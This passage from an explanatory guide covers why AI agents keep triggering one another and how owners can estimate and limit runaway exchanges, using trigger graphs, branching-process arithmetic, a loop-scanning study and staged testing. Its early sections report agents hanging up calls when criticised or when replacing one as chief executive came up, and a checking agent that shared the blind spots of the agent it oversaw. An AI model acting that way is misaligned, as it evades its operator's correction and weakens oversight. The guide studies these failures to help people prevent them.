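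An agent on a phone call can stop the conversation by hanging up, and Ratliff's agents did so even when he wanted to keep talking. When he discussed making Megan Flores, the agent in charge of sales and marketing, chief executive in place of another agent, Flores would often claim to have another meeting and hang up. Other agents also ended calls when he criticised their work. Ratliff suspects that the models learned this from how people behave in their training data.

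An owner can offer a similar choice for email by separating the decision to reply from the writing. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he sometimes uses a cheap model to decide whether an email needs a response, and a more expensive one only if it does. The first model can still decide wrongly, but this setup allows the agent to leave an email unanswered.

There is less evidence that models simply ignore instructions to be quiet. Firmer instructions ended the overnight chats at the office shop, and Ratliff's limit of one or two replies helped at HurumoAI. His limit is more specific than telling an agent to stop when a conversation is finished, because the agent only has to count replies. But the model still has to follow either instruction every time, so neither is a bound, a limit that is certain to end repetition whatever the model writes.

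### What training may contribute

Developers train most chat models to help a user who is talking to them. An assistant talking with one person should usually answer every message, and the person ends the conversation by leaving. When two assistants talk to each other, nothing prompts either one to stop replying.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its shop arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Ratliff gives much the same explanation for his agents, which he regards as assistants underneath their job titles. Both were mainly discussing favours to people, such as discounts and confidential information. The explanation can reasonably be extended to endless replies, but neither tested it by comparing models with different training.

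Flux's imaginary twin fits this explanation too. In a two-party conversation, every message an agent receives comes from the other party, but in a Discord channel it can also receive its own posts. Flux treated its own posts as someone else's. But clearer labels might have prevented the mistake without any change to the model, so the case doesn't show that training caused it.

According to Anthropic, agents already work together efficiently when one uses another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but they have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals. A tool call ends when the result comes back, but a discussion between equals has no set end, so the agents have to notice for themselves when it is over.

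Agents built on the same model may also miss the same things. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a group of people, somebody usually gets bored or has to leave, but if one copy of a model tends to answer a compliment with a compliment, another copy probably will too.

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Part of Cash's job was to stop Claudius from being too generous, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. A second agent that vets replies could have the same weakness if it uses the same model as the first.

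Models can also get stuck repeating themselves, because they choose each word partly based on the text so far, and a repeated phrase can make further repetition more likely. Shapira and colleagues note that developers have largely fixed this in newer models, although models that reason at length can still get stuck in loops, sometimes instead of taking a harder step that would be correct. In the excerpt from the office shop, the agents kept repeating "ultimate", "final" and "eternal" to each other, as this mechanism would predict. It can't explain the planning at HurumoAI, where the agents kept finding new things to discuss.

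Ratliff adds that his agents lack a sense of time. People in a two-hour chat know that they have other work to do, while an agent may receive only the latest messages and its instructions. Telling the agent the time wouldn't necessarily help, because Cash cited the length of the overnight exchange as an achievement.

### Tasks that are never finished

A missing end condition is the best supported of the proposed causes. Ash ran both the file check and the relay with Flux on the same model. The file check was to continue until nothing had changed, and Ash finished it in about three minutes. The relay had no end condition and every message had to include a question, so each reply created more work. It lasted at least an hour. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in other ways and the researchers tried each only once.

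The relay also shows that agents can answer one another endlessly while following their instructions. The researcher had asked for every post to be answered with a question, and the agent that kept answering old emails was also doing what it had been asked to do. In both cases, a model that followed instructions more faithfully would have continued for longer.

Other agents also get into circular exchanges. Cemri and colleagues (2025), who compiled MAST, a catalogue of how groups of agents fail, studied seven frameworks for building such groups and found agents repeating the same exchanges and increasing token use. That work is more than a year old, and the models have changed considerably since. But a task such as "discuss the offsite" still has no clear end, however good the model is.

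An end condition helps only if the agent can reach it. Ash could in principle have stopped its second task once the file was up to date, but the file would always start to go stale again. In Anthropic's server experiment, each agent had a clear goal, but one agent could finish only by undoing another's work. Owners who read each agent's instructions separately would find nothing wrong, so they need to compare the instructions of agents that share a system.

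Some tasks should continue for a long time. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects and review each other's findings. The agents using the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, at a roughly steady rate. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new, so an owner of such a system could count the accepted flaws to judge whether continuing was worthwhile. The offsite planners produced many messages but nothing that anyone could count as progress.

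### Exchanges that ended by themselves

Agents in conversation sometimes stop without help. Ash declared the files stable, Flux ended the conversation with its supposed twin, and most runs with the newer models in Anthropic's server experiment reached a settlement. In each case, the model had a reason to stop, such as an unchanged file or the discovery of a mistake. The agents at HurumoAI and in the office shop had no comparable reason, because they could always add another suggestion or compliment.

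How soon the agents stop also matters. The file check took three minutes and the confusion over the twin took six. The relay took about an hour, and the newer models in the server experiment took up to two hours to stop in most runs. At the rate of spending in the offsite exchange, an hour would cost $15. An hour of unwanted phone calls or purchase orders could do far more damage, even if the agents then stopped.

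An exchange can also restart after it has ended. If Flux's job for checking Ash's messages was still active after the relay, a new post from Ash on any subject could have restarted the conversation. An agent that has stopped replying to one person may also still reply to the next, as Ash did each time somebody new joined the argument.

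## Estimating whether one message will set off many

A trigger graph shows an owner which agents could keep one another going. How likely they are to do so depends on how often one run starts another, which the owner can estimate from records of past runs with some arithmetic.

### Drawing the trigger graph

Suppose a small consultancy has four agents. To draw their graph, the owner first lists what starts each agent and everything the agent can write to.

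| Agent | What starts it | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | An email arriving in the bookings inbox | Emails to clients; calendar entries |
| Preparation | A new or changed calendar entry | Notes in a shared folder; a link to the notes in the calendar entry |
| Filing | A new or changed file in the shared folder | An index file in the same folder; a summary emailed to the bookings inbox |
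| Reporting | A timer on Monday mornings | A chat message to the director |

The owner draws each agent as a point, then checks each item in the last column against the triggers in the middle column. If an item would fire a trigger, the owner draws an arrow from the agent that produced the item to the agent that the trigger starts. A calendar entry from the booking agent starts the preparation agent, whose notes start the filing agent, whose summary starts the booking agent. These three agents form a loop that passes through a calendar, a shared folder and an inbox.

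Two of the agents can also restart themselves. When the preparation agent puts a link to its notes in the calendar entry, the entry changes and the agent's trigger fires again. The filing agent keeps its index in the folder it watches, so every update to the index counts as a changed file.

The booking agent also emails clients, whose out-of-office replies arrive in the bookings inbox. The owner can add a point for these automatic replies, with one arrow from the booking agent and another back to it. Ordinary software needs points too. If an agent logs each incoming email in a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet is set to email the same inbox whenever it changes, every log entry produces another email to log. Smart homes have similar hidden connections, which *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) calls "covert rules". In its example, a person turns on the television remotely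 on the way home, and a second rule opens a window when the television comes on.

Loops are easy to miss in a larger graph. To find them, the owner can cross out any point that has no arrows coming in or none going out, along with its remaining arrows, and repeat until no such points are left. The owner can cross out the reporting agent right away, since only a timer starts it. If this process removes every point, the graph has no loops. Otherwise, what remains contains at least one.

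It is safer to draw the arrows from the agents' permissions than from their instructions, because the model chooses which tools to use. An agent that can email anyone has an arrow to every agent that responds to an inbox. The graph can also change while the agents are running, as it did when Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages. A loop can also include an agent that runs on a heartbeat. The timer fixes how often that agent runs, so the loop can continue forever without speeding up.

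Some loops end by themselves. Database engineers draw the same kind of graph for rules that run when data changes, and Debray and Hickey, in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, discuss a rule that cuts every salary by 10 percent whenever the average is above 100. Each cut triggers the rule again until the average is no longer above 100. With a threshold of zero, the cuts would never stop. Debray and Hickey can work this out in advance because the rule always does the same thing. An owner has to estimate how likely each step is when a language model is involved, because the model doesn't always respond the same way.

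### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new runs that one run starts. It comes from the theory of branching processes, which mathematicians have used to study how surnames spread and die out. Epidemiologists use the same measure for the spread of infections.

If R is 0.5, 100 runs start 50 more on average, and those 50 start 25. A single run leads to an average of R runs in the next round, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the first run, is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 runs when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so a small change in behaviour matters much more when R is already close to 1.

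If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and the cascade may never die out by itself. It can still end early if the first few runs happen to start no others. If R is exactly 1 and the number of new runs each run starts varies, the cascade is certain to end eventually, but its average size is infinite. In the shop with the shared inbox, each run started exactly one other, so R was 1 without any variation and the exchange could not die out by itself.

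### Five agents in one channel

Suppose five agents share a channel, and each answers any message from another with probability p. Each message reaches four other agents, so R = 4p.

At p = 0.2, R is 0.8 and one agent's message leads to 5 messages on average, including itself. Most exchanges are shorter. The other four agents all stay silent with probability 0.8⁴, so about 41 percent of messages get no answer. Roughly one exchange in 20 reaches 20 messages or more. If a person posts the first message, all five agents can answer it, and they write one answer on average, which again leads to an average of 5 agent messages.

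At p = 0.3, R is 1.2. To find the chance that an exchange dies out, call that chance q and consider the four agents that see the first message. Each one either stays silent, with probability 0.7, or answers, with probability 0.3, in which case the exchange that follows its answer must also die out. All four have to go one of these two ways, so:

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴

Putting q = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.24. Putting 0.24 back in gives 0.36, then 0.42, and the result settles at 0.60. The exchange therefore has about a 40 percent chance of not dying out, so the owner needs a limit, such as a cap on the number of messages.

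This is hard to discover by testing. The exchanges that end at p = 0.3 average about 5.4 messages, nearly the same as in the safer channel. An owner who tests the channel five times has an 8 percent chance of seeing all five exchanges end normally.

Adding agents raises R, just as making each agent more likely to respond does. When p is 0.2, adding a sixth agent means each message reaches five others, which raises R from 0.8 to 1 even if the agents' instructions stay the same. A seventh agent raises it to 1.2. R reaches 1 when p equals one divided by the number of other agents, which is 25 percent in a channel of five agents and 5 percent in a channel of 21.

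### Different agents and different channels

Agents in a real deployment don't all respond at the same rate, so a single p won't describe them. Suppose the shop's owner has improved its triggers. The checking agent now reviews 80 percent of the reply agent's answers, and only half of its comments start the reply agent again. In addition, 30 percent of answers get an automatic acknowledgement from the customer's own system, which also starts the reply agent. The average numbers of new runs are then:

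| | Started by one reply run | Started by one checking run |
|---|---|---|
| New reply runs | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| New checking runs | 0.8 | 0 |

Epidemiologists use such a table, called a next-generation matrix, when an infection spreads differently among different groups. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that each entry gives how many new cases a single case in one group causes in another. *Construction of next-generation matrices* (Diekmann et al., 2009) defines R for the whole system as the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which for a matrix like this one is the largest. It is the factor by which the numbers eventually grow or shrink each round.

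One reply run in the shop starts 1.1 runs on average, but the chain still tends to die out because 0.8 of those are checking runs, each of which starts only half a run on average. The following rounds average 0.73, 0.66 and 0.49 runs, and the ratio between rounds settles at 0.8. This is the eigenvalue of the matrix, the larger solution of λ² = 0.3λ + 0.5 × 0.8. A few lines of code can find the eigenvalue of a larger matrix.

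The exact average number of runs depends on where the cascade starts. It is 6 after a reply run and 4 after a checking run, while the formula 1/(1 − R) gives 5. If more customers start using their own agents and the acknowledgements rise from 30 to 60 percent, the eigenvalue reaches 1 even if nothing changes at the shop.

An agent that is more likely to respond in one channel than in another can have a separate row and column for each channel. Most entries in a large matrix will be zero, because an entry can be above zero only where the trigger graph has an arrow.

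### Why cost outruns the number of runs

An agent usually has to reread the conversation each time it runs. Suppose each run reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, plus 200 tokens for each earlier message. The first run reads 10,000 tokens and the hundredth reads 29,800. Together, the 100 runs read about 2 million tokens, about half of them from earlier messages.

The fixed part grows in proportion to the number of runs, n, but the rereading grows with n(n − 1)/2. The second hundred runs therefore use about 4 million tokens, twice as many as the first hundred. A thousand runs use about 110 million, 55 times as many as the first hundred.

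Rare long exchanges account for much of the rereading. In the five-agent channel at p = 0.2, the average exchange has 5 runs, and in an exchange of exactly that length the agents reread 10 messages in total. But the average across all exchanges is 50 messages, because agents reread so many in the longest ones. An owner who budgets for rereading based on the average length will underestimate it by a factor of five.

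Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop the growth. Sending the model only recent messages does stop it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game whose software sends the model the current state of a room and its recent events. If an agent in the example above saw only the last 50 messages, no run would read more than 20,000 tokens.

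### How often agents answer one another

Most measurements come from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where only AI agents can post. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that 9.6 percent of 223,316 comments from Moltbook's first week received a direct reply, compared with 36.2 percent in a sample from Reddit, a forum for people. Half of the Moltbook replies arrived within five seconds.

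Posts with any comments received 5.57 direct replies on average, comments on posts received 0.153, and replies to those comments received 0.008. Because posts attract far more replies than comments do, Eziz treated the first round separately and divided 5.57 by 1 − 0.154, where 0.154 measures how quickly threads thin out with depth. This gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the observed 6.43. The test is fairly weak because all the figures come from the same threads, but it suggests that a single R gives roughly the right total even when the reply rate falls sharply with depth.

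Other samples from Moltbook show similarly low reply rates. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 0.07 replies per comment in the first three and a half days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that 6.6 percent of 11.25 million comments were replies to other comments, and that no chain went deeper than seven levels. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same subjects, and found that 6.4 percent of comments on Moltbook were replies to other comments, versus 66.3 percent on Reddit.

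These rates would put R far below 1, but they may not apply to a work channel. A Moltbook agent has a huge supply of posts to choose from, and many comments may never reach another agent. In a channel where every message fires every trigger, each agent receives each message. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that agents engaged more closely with a comment they were answering than with a post they were commenting on. 27 percent of their replies had no words in common with the message they answered, compared with 56 percent of comments on posts. This makes it more plausible that agents answer more often when they receive a specific message, but doesn't show that they do.

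Guo and colleagues tested a setup closer to the five-agent channel. They put five game characters, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one room and had one character start an interaction with another. In all 20 trials, the replies continued until they reached the ten-step limit. When the software made a reply less likely at each step, all 20 exchanges ended on their own, after 4.4 steps on average. That rule was the software's only way to let a chain fade out, so the replies that ran to the limit without it probably reflect the design of the game more than the model's choices. A channel that posts whatever the model writes has a similar design.

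If the model does decide whether to speak, its decision may depend mostly on the topic. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a useful message and asked them to choose when to post it in an unfolding group chat between people. The models posted it before any participant would have wanted it 46 percent of the time. They cited only the message's relevance in 92.8 percent of their stated reasons for speaking, and considered waiting in 0.14 percent. Agents that decide this way would have a high p whenever a conversation related to their job. But the test used a single message in conversations between people, so it can't give a value of p for agents answering one another.

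### Where the model fails

The branching model assumes that each agent decides independently whether to answer a message. In practice, a message that interests one agent will often interest the others. Suppose that in the five-agent channel, the other four agents all answer the same 20 percent of messages and ignore the rest. R is still 0.8 and the average exchange still has 5 messages, but 80 percent of exchanges now end after the first message, so the others must be much longer. Moltbook has an extreme version of this imbalance. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 0.16 percent of posts have 52.8 percent of all comments, about 1,700 per post. Most of these comments are short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots.

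The model also assumes that each message starts a separate run. With R at 1.2, it predicts an average of 56,000 new messages in the sixtieth round, but five agents that each posted once per round would write only five. Agents that fall behind usually read several messages at once. If each agent read everything new in a single run and answered the whole batch with probability 0.3, every round would have at least a 17 percent chance that nobody answered. The exchange would then be certain to end, and would last at most about six rounds on average. But an agent may well be more likely to answer a batch of four messages than a single one, which would make the exchange last longer.

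Agents also run out of new things to say on a topic. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that Moltbook agents increasingly rephrased earlier comments as threads went deeper, and that most chains ended after the second comment. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) compared the shape of larger threads with that of a branching process whose R is exactly 1. In such a process, a thread with ten times as many comments should be about three times as deep and three times as wide. On Moltbook, such a thread was about 1.3 times as deep and nearly 13 times as wide, so agents were mostly adding comments near the top.

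A reply chance that falls with depth fits this better. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) models online discussions by giving each of N people a 1/(N + r) chance of replying to a message at depth r. With five participants, a constant chance of one in five would make R equal to 1 and the average number of messages infinite. With the falling chance, the average is about 4.2 messages, including the original post. But the formula is an assumption about people, and agents may not follow it. The overnight chats at the office shop continued after their topic was finished.

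Memory can raise or lower p. An agent that can see it has already answered a question may stay silent, while one that has saved an instruction to keep in touch with another agent may reply more often. R is therefore more useful for comparing set-ups, and for finding those where R is close to 1, than for predicting how long a particular exchange will last.

### Measuring R from records

If the records show what started each run, the owner can estimate R by dividing the number of runs started by other runs by the total number of runs. For example, if customers or timers started 200 of 1,000 runs and other runs started the remaining 800, R is 0.8, and each outside event led to 5 runs on average. Counting the same runs separately for each pair of agents gives the matrix entries.

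Calculated this way, R is always below 1, even for a runaway cascade, because no earlier run started the first one. If an owner halts a chain of 100 runs by hand, earlier runs started 99 of them, so the estimate is 0.99. But the last run never had a chance to start another, and leaving it out of the total gives the correct figure of 1. Runs near the end of the records cause the same problem. Eziz dealt with this by measuring replies within a fixed time, such as an hour, and leaving out unanswered comments with less than an hour of records after them.

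Without lineage, an owner might count any activity that follows a message, which can produce almost any number. *AI-Gram* (2026) calculates a reproduction number (R) for themes among agents that post images. It counts the agents that post on a theme within 48 hours of the first post and multiplies the count by three. As the paper acknowledges, a single later post gives an R of 3, and the count doesn't show that the first post caused the later one.

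A channel can be dangerous even if the average across all channels looks safe. Eziz found that 11 percent of comments in Moltbook's social communities received a reply, but only about 2 percent in its technical ones. Messages from the same thread also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of messages from different threads. When Eziz used only one comment from each thread, the overall reply rate fell from 9.6 to 7.2 percent.

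Before deployment there are no records, so the owner has to produce some. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. For the five-agent channel, the owner could post 100 typical agent messages in a test channel and count the direct answers. If there are 80, the best estimate of R is 0.8, but even if the agents reply independently, the true value could easily be between 0.64 and 0.96. One message would lead to about 3 messages on average at the low end of that range and 25 at the high end.

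## Checking for loops without a limit before deployment

R only describes how exchanges go on average. Before putting agents to work, an owner also needs to know whether anything is certain to stop an exchange that doesn't die out on its own. A programmer can check part of this by reading the agents' code to find every path that repeats and every limit on it. The owner also needs a live test to see how often the model chooses to continue and what happens to an email after the agent sends it, since neither can be learned from the code.

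### Exits that depend on the model

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, a July 2026 study by Hou and colleagues, defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through an agent's code keeps triggering model calls, tools or other agents without an effective condition to end it. The path must also repeat something costly or keep adding to stored data. "Infinite" refers to the missing limit, so such a loop may still end after two rounds nearly every time, and an owner could use the agent for months without noticing the problem.

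Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. It contains a wrapper, a piece of code that stands between the rest of the program and the model. The wrapper works like this:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model returns a message and a status, which shows whether it wants to use a tool.
3. If the model wants a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
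4. As long as the status still shows a tool request, the wrapper goes back to step 1.

The loop ends only when the model stops asking for searches, which is a model-dependent exit. The wrapper doesn't limit the number of searches or the running time, and each search lengthens the conversation sent to the model. The code contains a "break" command, but it ends only the inner loop that goes through the model's tool requests. If the model asks for a tool other than web search, the wrapper adds nothing to the conversation and sends it again.

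A counter could stop this wrapper after eight rounds, whatever the model returns. *Ending a chat*, from the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, describes ending a chat either after a set number of automatic replies, regardless of what the model writes, or when a message contains "DONE!", which requires a model to write that word. Cash and Claudius said several times that their overnight conversation was over, but a check for "DONE!" would have stopped them only if one of them had used that exact word.

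An owner can also disable a limit by combining it with another condition. Microsoft's AutoGen framework lets owners join stopping conditions with "and" or "or". A chat that stops when a model writes "DONE" or after 20 messages has a limit. If the owner joins those conditions with "and" instead, the chat can continue past 20 messages for as long as neither model writes "DONE".

### How IAL-SCAN searches the code

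Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN, a scanner that looks for these loops in Python projects without running the code. Searching for ordinary loop commands would miss many of them, because the framework often does the repeating. In the example in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for the framework LangGraph, step "a" leads to step "b", which leads back to "a". The programmer creates this loop by connecting the two steps in both directions, without writing a loop command.

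IAL-SCAN works in five steps:

1. **Translate the code into a common form.** The same limit may be `max_turns` in one framework and `recursion_limit` in another. The scanner records loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and bounds in a single vocabulary for eight frameworks.
2. **Build a dependence graph.** The points include whatever controls repetition, the costly calls and the changes that make stored data grow. Arrows show which can lead to which, including connections that only the framework creates. For Bisheng's wrapper, they run from the loop to the model call, on to the growing conversation and back to the loop.
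3. **Find the cycles.** These are groups of points in which each point can reach all the others. The scanner drops cycles that the agent can never reach and harmless repetition, such as fetching a long list page by page.
4. **Look for a bound on each cycle.** The scanner works out what decides whether the cycle continues, and whether any bound covers the whole repeated path. In Bisheng's wrapper, the model's status decides and there is no bound.
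5. **Filter the candidates with a language model.** GPT-5.5 receives the relevant code for unclear cases. It can only remove candidates, and the code has to support its reason.

### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 public agent projects totaling 33 million lines of code. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model reduced these to 74 findings. Two researchers read each finding and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of the projects scanned.

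| Type of loop | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Group chats of agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow that lead back to earlier ones | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The group chats most resemble the conversations at HurumoAI and in the office shop. Retry loops are more common and easier to overlook, since programmers add them to make an agent more reliable. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The planner in another project, LiteRAG, keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept.

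The researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the results don't show how often any of them fails to stop in use. Sixty-five of the 68 loops could run up large bills and tie up the model, and 19 could fill the model's context window, the most text it can process at once.

### Which parts of the scanner matter

Hou and colleagues ran an ablation on the 264 projects with candidates, removing one part of the scanner at a time to see what each contributed. They also ran the complete scanner three times.

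| Version | Candidates | Findings | Confirmed loops | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first run | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Complete, second run | 340 | 73 | 64 | 9 |
| Complete, third run | 340 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without knowledge of frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the check for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check for bounds | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
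| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| Without the language model | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The language model and knowledge of the frameworks both clearly matter, because removing either adds more than 200 false alarms. The evidence for the bound check is much weaker. Without it, the scanner did exactly as well as the complete version did on its third run, although Hou and colleagues conclude that the check improves the results. The language model may be filtering out most of the bounded loops that the check would remove.

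The model is also the unreliable step. The first four steps gave the same 340 candidates every time, while the model kept between 60 and 68 of the real loops. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept only 41. An owner checking a single project can skip the model and read every candidate, since the 264 projects averaged 1.3 candidates each. Without the model, the scan took under four seconds per project.

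### A coding agent as the alternative

An owner could instead ask a general coding agent to look for unlimited loops. Hou and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, also running on GPT-5.5, and it found 50 of the 68 loops. It raised 140 alerts in total and used 34 times as many tokens as IAL-SCAN. A simpler method, in which the model read files one at a time, found 23 of them.

The comparison favours IAL-SCAN in two ways. The 68 loops are those IAL-SCAN had already found, so it could not miss any of them. Codex also had only three minutes per project, and it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects. Codex might do much better with a newer model and an hour to work. An owner who already has a coding agent could reasonably run it alongside IAL-SCAN.

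### Why 91.9 percent precision says little about missed loops

IAL-SCAN's precision is 91.9 percent, since 68 of its 74 findings were real. The loops in the other six had limits, but in places the scanner couldn't interpret, such as a counter outside the loop. Precision this high means that an owner should take a finding seriously. A project without findings may still be unsafe, because precision doesn't account for the loops a scanner misses.

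To look for loops the scanner had missed, Hou and colleagues checked 239 places in the code that only the other two methods had flagged. Seven were real loops. The scanner had found 68 of the 75 known loops in those projects, or 91 percent. The true share is lower if all three methods missed some.

The researchers didn't run the other methods on the remaining 6,285 projects, where IAL-SCAN found no candidates. If one in 100 of those projects contains a loop without a limit, the scanner missed about 63, nearly as many as it found. The scanner also covers only Python code built with the eight frameworks, so it can't check an agent whose steps are set up in a product like Copilot Studio.

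### Default limits in the main frameworks

Most frameworks limit repetition, but their default limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The figures in the table come from LangChain's *Graph API*, the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Running agents*, and CrewAI's *Agents*.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Rounds of steps in one run | 10,007 | Error |
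| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model turns in one run | 10 | Error |
| CrewAI | Rounds of work on one task | 20 or 25 | The agent gives its best answer |

CrewAI's documentation gives conflicting figures for the limit. Its *Agents* page says 20, while another page for the same version says 25, so an owner who relies on the limit should set it explicitly. AG2 and AutoGen offer several stopping conditions, and the owner needs to choose at least one that doesn't depend on what a model writes.

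LangGraph's default limit of 10,007 rounds is very high. If model calls and tool calls alternate, it allows about 5,000 model calls, which would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per pair of calls. LangChain's help page still gives 1,000 as an example of a raised limit, though that is about a tenth of the current default.

Some other defaults in CrewAI make long runs more likely. Runs have no time limit unless the owner sets one. If the owner turns on planning, the agent may keep revising its plan "until ready", which depends on the model's output. When a conversation outgrows the context window, CrewAI summarizes it and continues, unless the owner has set it to stop with an error. Summarizing helps with long tasks, but it also removes a limit that would have ended some runaway loops by accident.

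### A limit on the wrong loop

A limit works only if it counts the repetition the owner is worried about. Suppose a program has a writing agent and a reviewing agent, each with a limit of ten turns per run. When the reviewer rejects a draft, the program starts the writer again. After 50 rejections, the two agents may have used 1,000 turns without either exceeding its limit, because each run starts counting from zero. To stop this loop, the program needs a limit on the number of rejections.

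Retries can have the same effect. When an agent reaches its turn limit and stops with an error, the software that started it may treat the error as a temporary failure and restart it with ten new turns.

A limit on the outer loop can also leave an inner loop without a limit. LangGraph counts rounds of steps, so a loop inside a single step, written like the one in NVIDIA's assistant, would count as one round no matter how many times it called the model.

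Event triggers add a loop outside all of these. An example in the Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* waits for a person to type, starts a run, prints the answer and repeats indefinitely. This is safe as long as a person has to type each message. With an email trigger, another agent can take that person's place, and every email starts a run with a new turn limit. AutoGen's stopping conditions also reset after each run, according to Microsoft. In the shop with the shared inbox, each run might take two turns, so the agents could keep exchanging emails without ever reaching a limit of ten. To stop them, the limit has to count across runs.

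### Loops that no single project contains

A code scan is unlikely to find the shop's loop. The reply agent's code reads an email, sends an answer and ends, and the checking agent's code reads an answer, sends a comment and ends. Neither project contains a cycle, because the agents are connected through an inbox and two trigger settings. Hou and colleagues include only failures visible in source code. Scanning both projects together would help only if the scanner also knew where each email arrives and which agent it starts.

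The owner's trigger graph can fill this gap for agents inside the business, but it can't show what a customer's agent will do. Neither the graph nor the code shows whether the shop's own agents will keep answering. The owner can test this by sending them messages and counting the runs that follow.

### A staged test

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommend testing agents in four stages: simple simulations, a sandbox, a limited pilot and full deployment with monitoring. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system in which actions have no outside effects. If the results of two stages disagree, the owner should find out why before continuing. They assume that one organisation controls all the agents. The shop doesn't control its customers' systems, so it has to build stand-ins for them.

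In the simulation, the owner can give the reply agent a few typical emails by hand and see whether it ever leaves one unanswered. If it replies every time to an email that says only "thank you", its instructions or its trigger need changing before a larger test is worthwhile.

The sandbox needs the real triggers, connected to test inboxes, with all outgoing email redirected to test addresses. The agents should have the same models, instructions and tools as in deployment, because even a small change in wording can alter how they interact. The test itself also needs a hard limit, such as 50 runs per message, enforced by ordinary code.

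The owner then sends seeded messages, which are test messages written to start particular kinds of exchange:

| Seeded message | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A question about a parcel | Whether an ordinary exchange ends |
| A short thank-you | Whether the agent can leave an email unanswered |
| A question from an address that automatically acknowledges every email | Whether two automatic systems keep each other going |
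| A question from a simulated customer's agent that always asks another | Whether anything stops an exchange that the other side never ends |
| A question about an order while the order database is switched off | Whether retries end |

The last two rows follow Reid and colleagues' advice to include a malfunctioning agent and failing tools. Such tests find rare failures better than repeating normal conditions many times.

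Testers should send one message at a time and wait for all activity to stop before sending the next, so that every run in between was triggered by that message. The wait has to be longer than the longest timer interval. If an agent checks for work every 30 minutes, an exchange that has been quiet for ten minutes may resume at the next check.

Each kind of message needs several trials. In the five-agent channel where R was 1.2, testing ten exchanges instead of five cuts the chance that all of them end normally from 8 percent to 0.6 percent.

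### Deciding whether the agents pass

The owner should set the pass criterion before seeing any results. For the shop, a reasonable criterion is that no message reaches the test's limit of 50 runs and that R stays below 1 even when doubled. If 50 messages start 50 runs, which lead to 30 more, R is 30 divided by 80, or 0.375. Doubled, that is 0.75, so the shop passes. With 70 follow-on runs, R would be about 0.58, or about 1.2 when doubled, and the shop would fail even if every exchange had ended.

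The doubling is an example of what Reid and colleagues call a safety factor. They suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a number that reflects how far the simulation may differ from real use, but they don't recommend particular values. Two is a guess, and a shop whose customers use many unfamiliar systems might choose a higher number.

A safety factor doesn't help if the test finds no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero. A common statistical rule is that if none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 messages without a runaway exchange, the rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, a shop that receives 40 emails a day would average more than one runaway exchange a day. A test of practical size can find a set-up that often causes runaway exchanges, but it can't replace a limit on the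 loop.

In the pilot, the agents answer a small share of real customers. Staff often check every reply at this stage, but Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide problems between agents. A person who has to approve each email will stop a loop but may not notice it. The pilot should therefore include a period in which the agents send emails without approval, with a low limit on the number of runs.

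The results apply only to the set-up the owner tested. A new model version, a reworded instruction or an added tool can change how the agents respond to one another, so the owner needs to repeat the sandbox test after each change. Customers can also change their systems without telling the shop, so the owner has to keep counting follow-on runs after launch.

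## Stopping one agent's output from starting another agent

In the shop with the shared inbox, the exchange continues because each agent's trigger fires on the other agent's emails. The owner can change the triggers so that those emails don't start either agent. The hard part is distinguishing an agent's message from a person's, and an unwanted message from one that another agent should act on.

### Ignoring an agent's own messages

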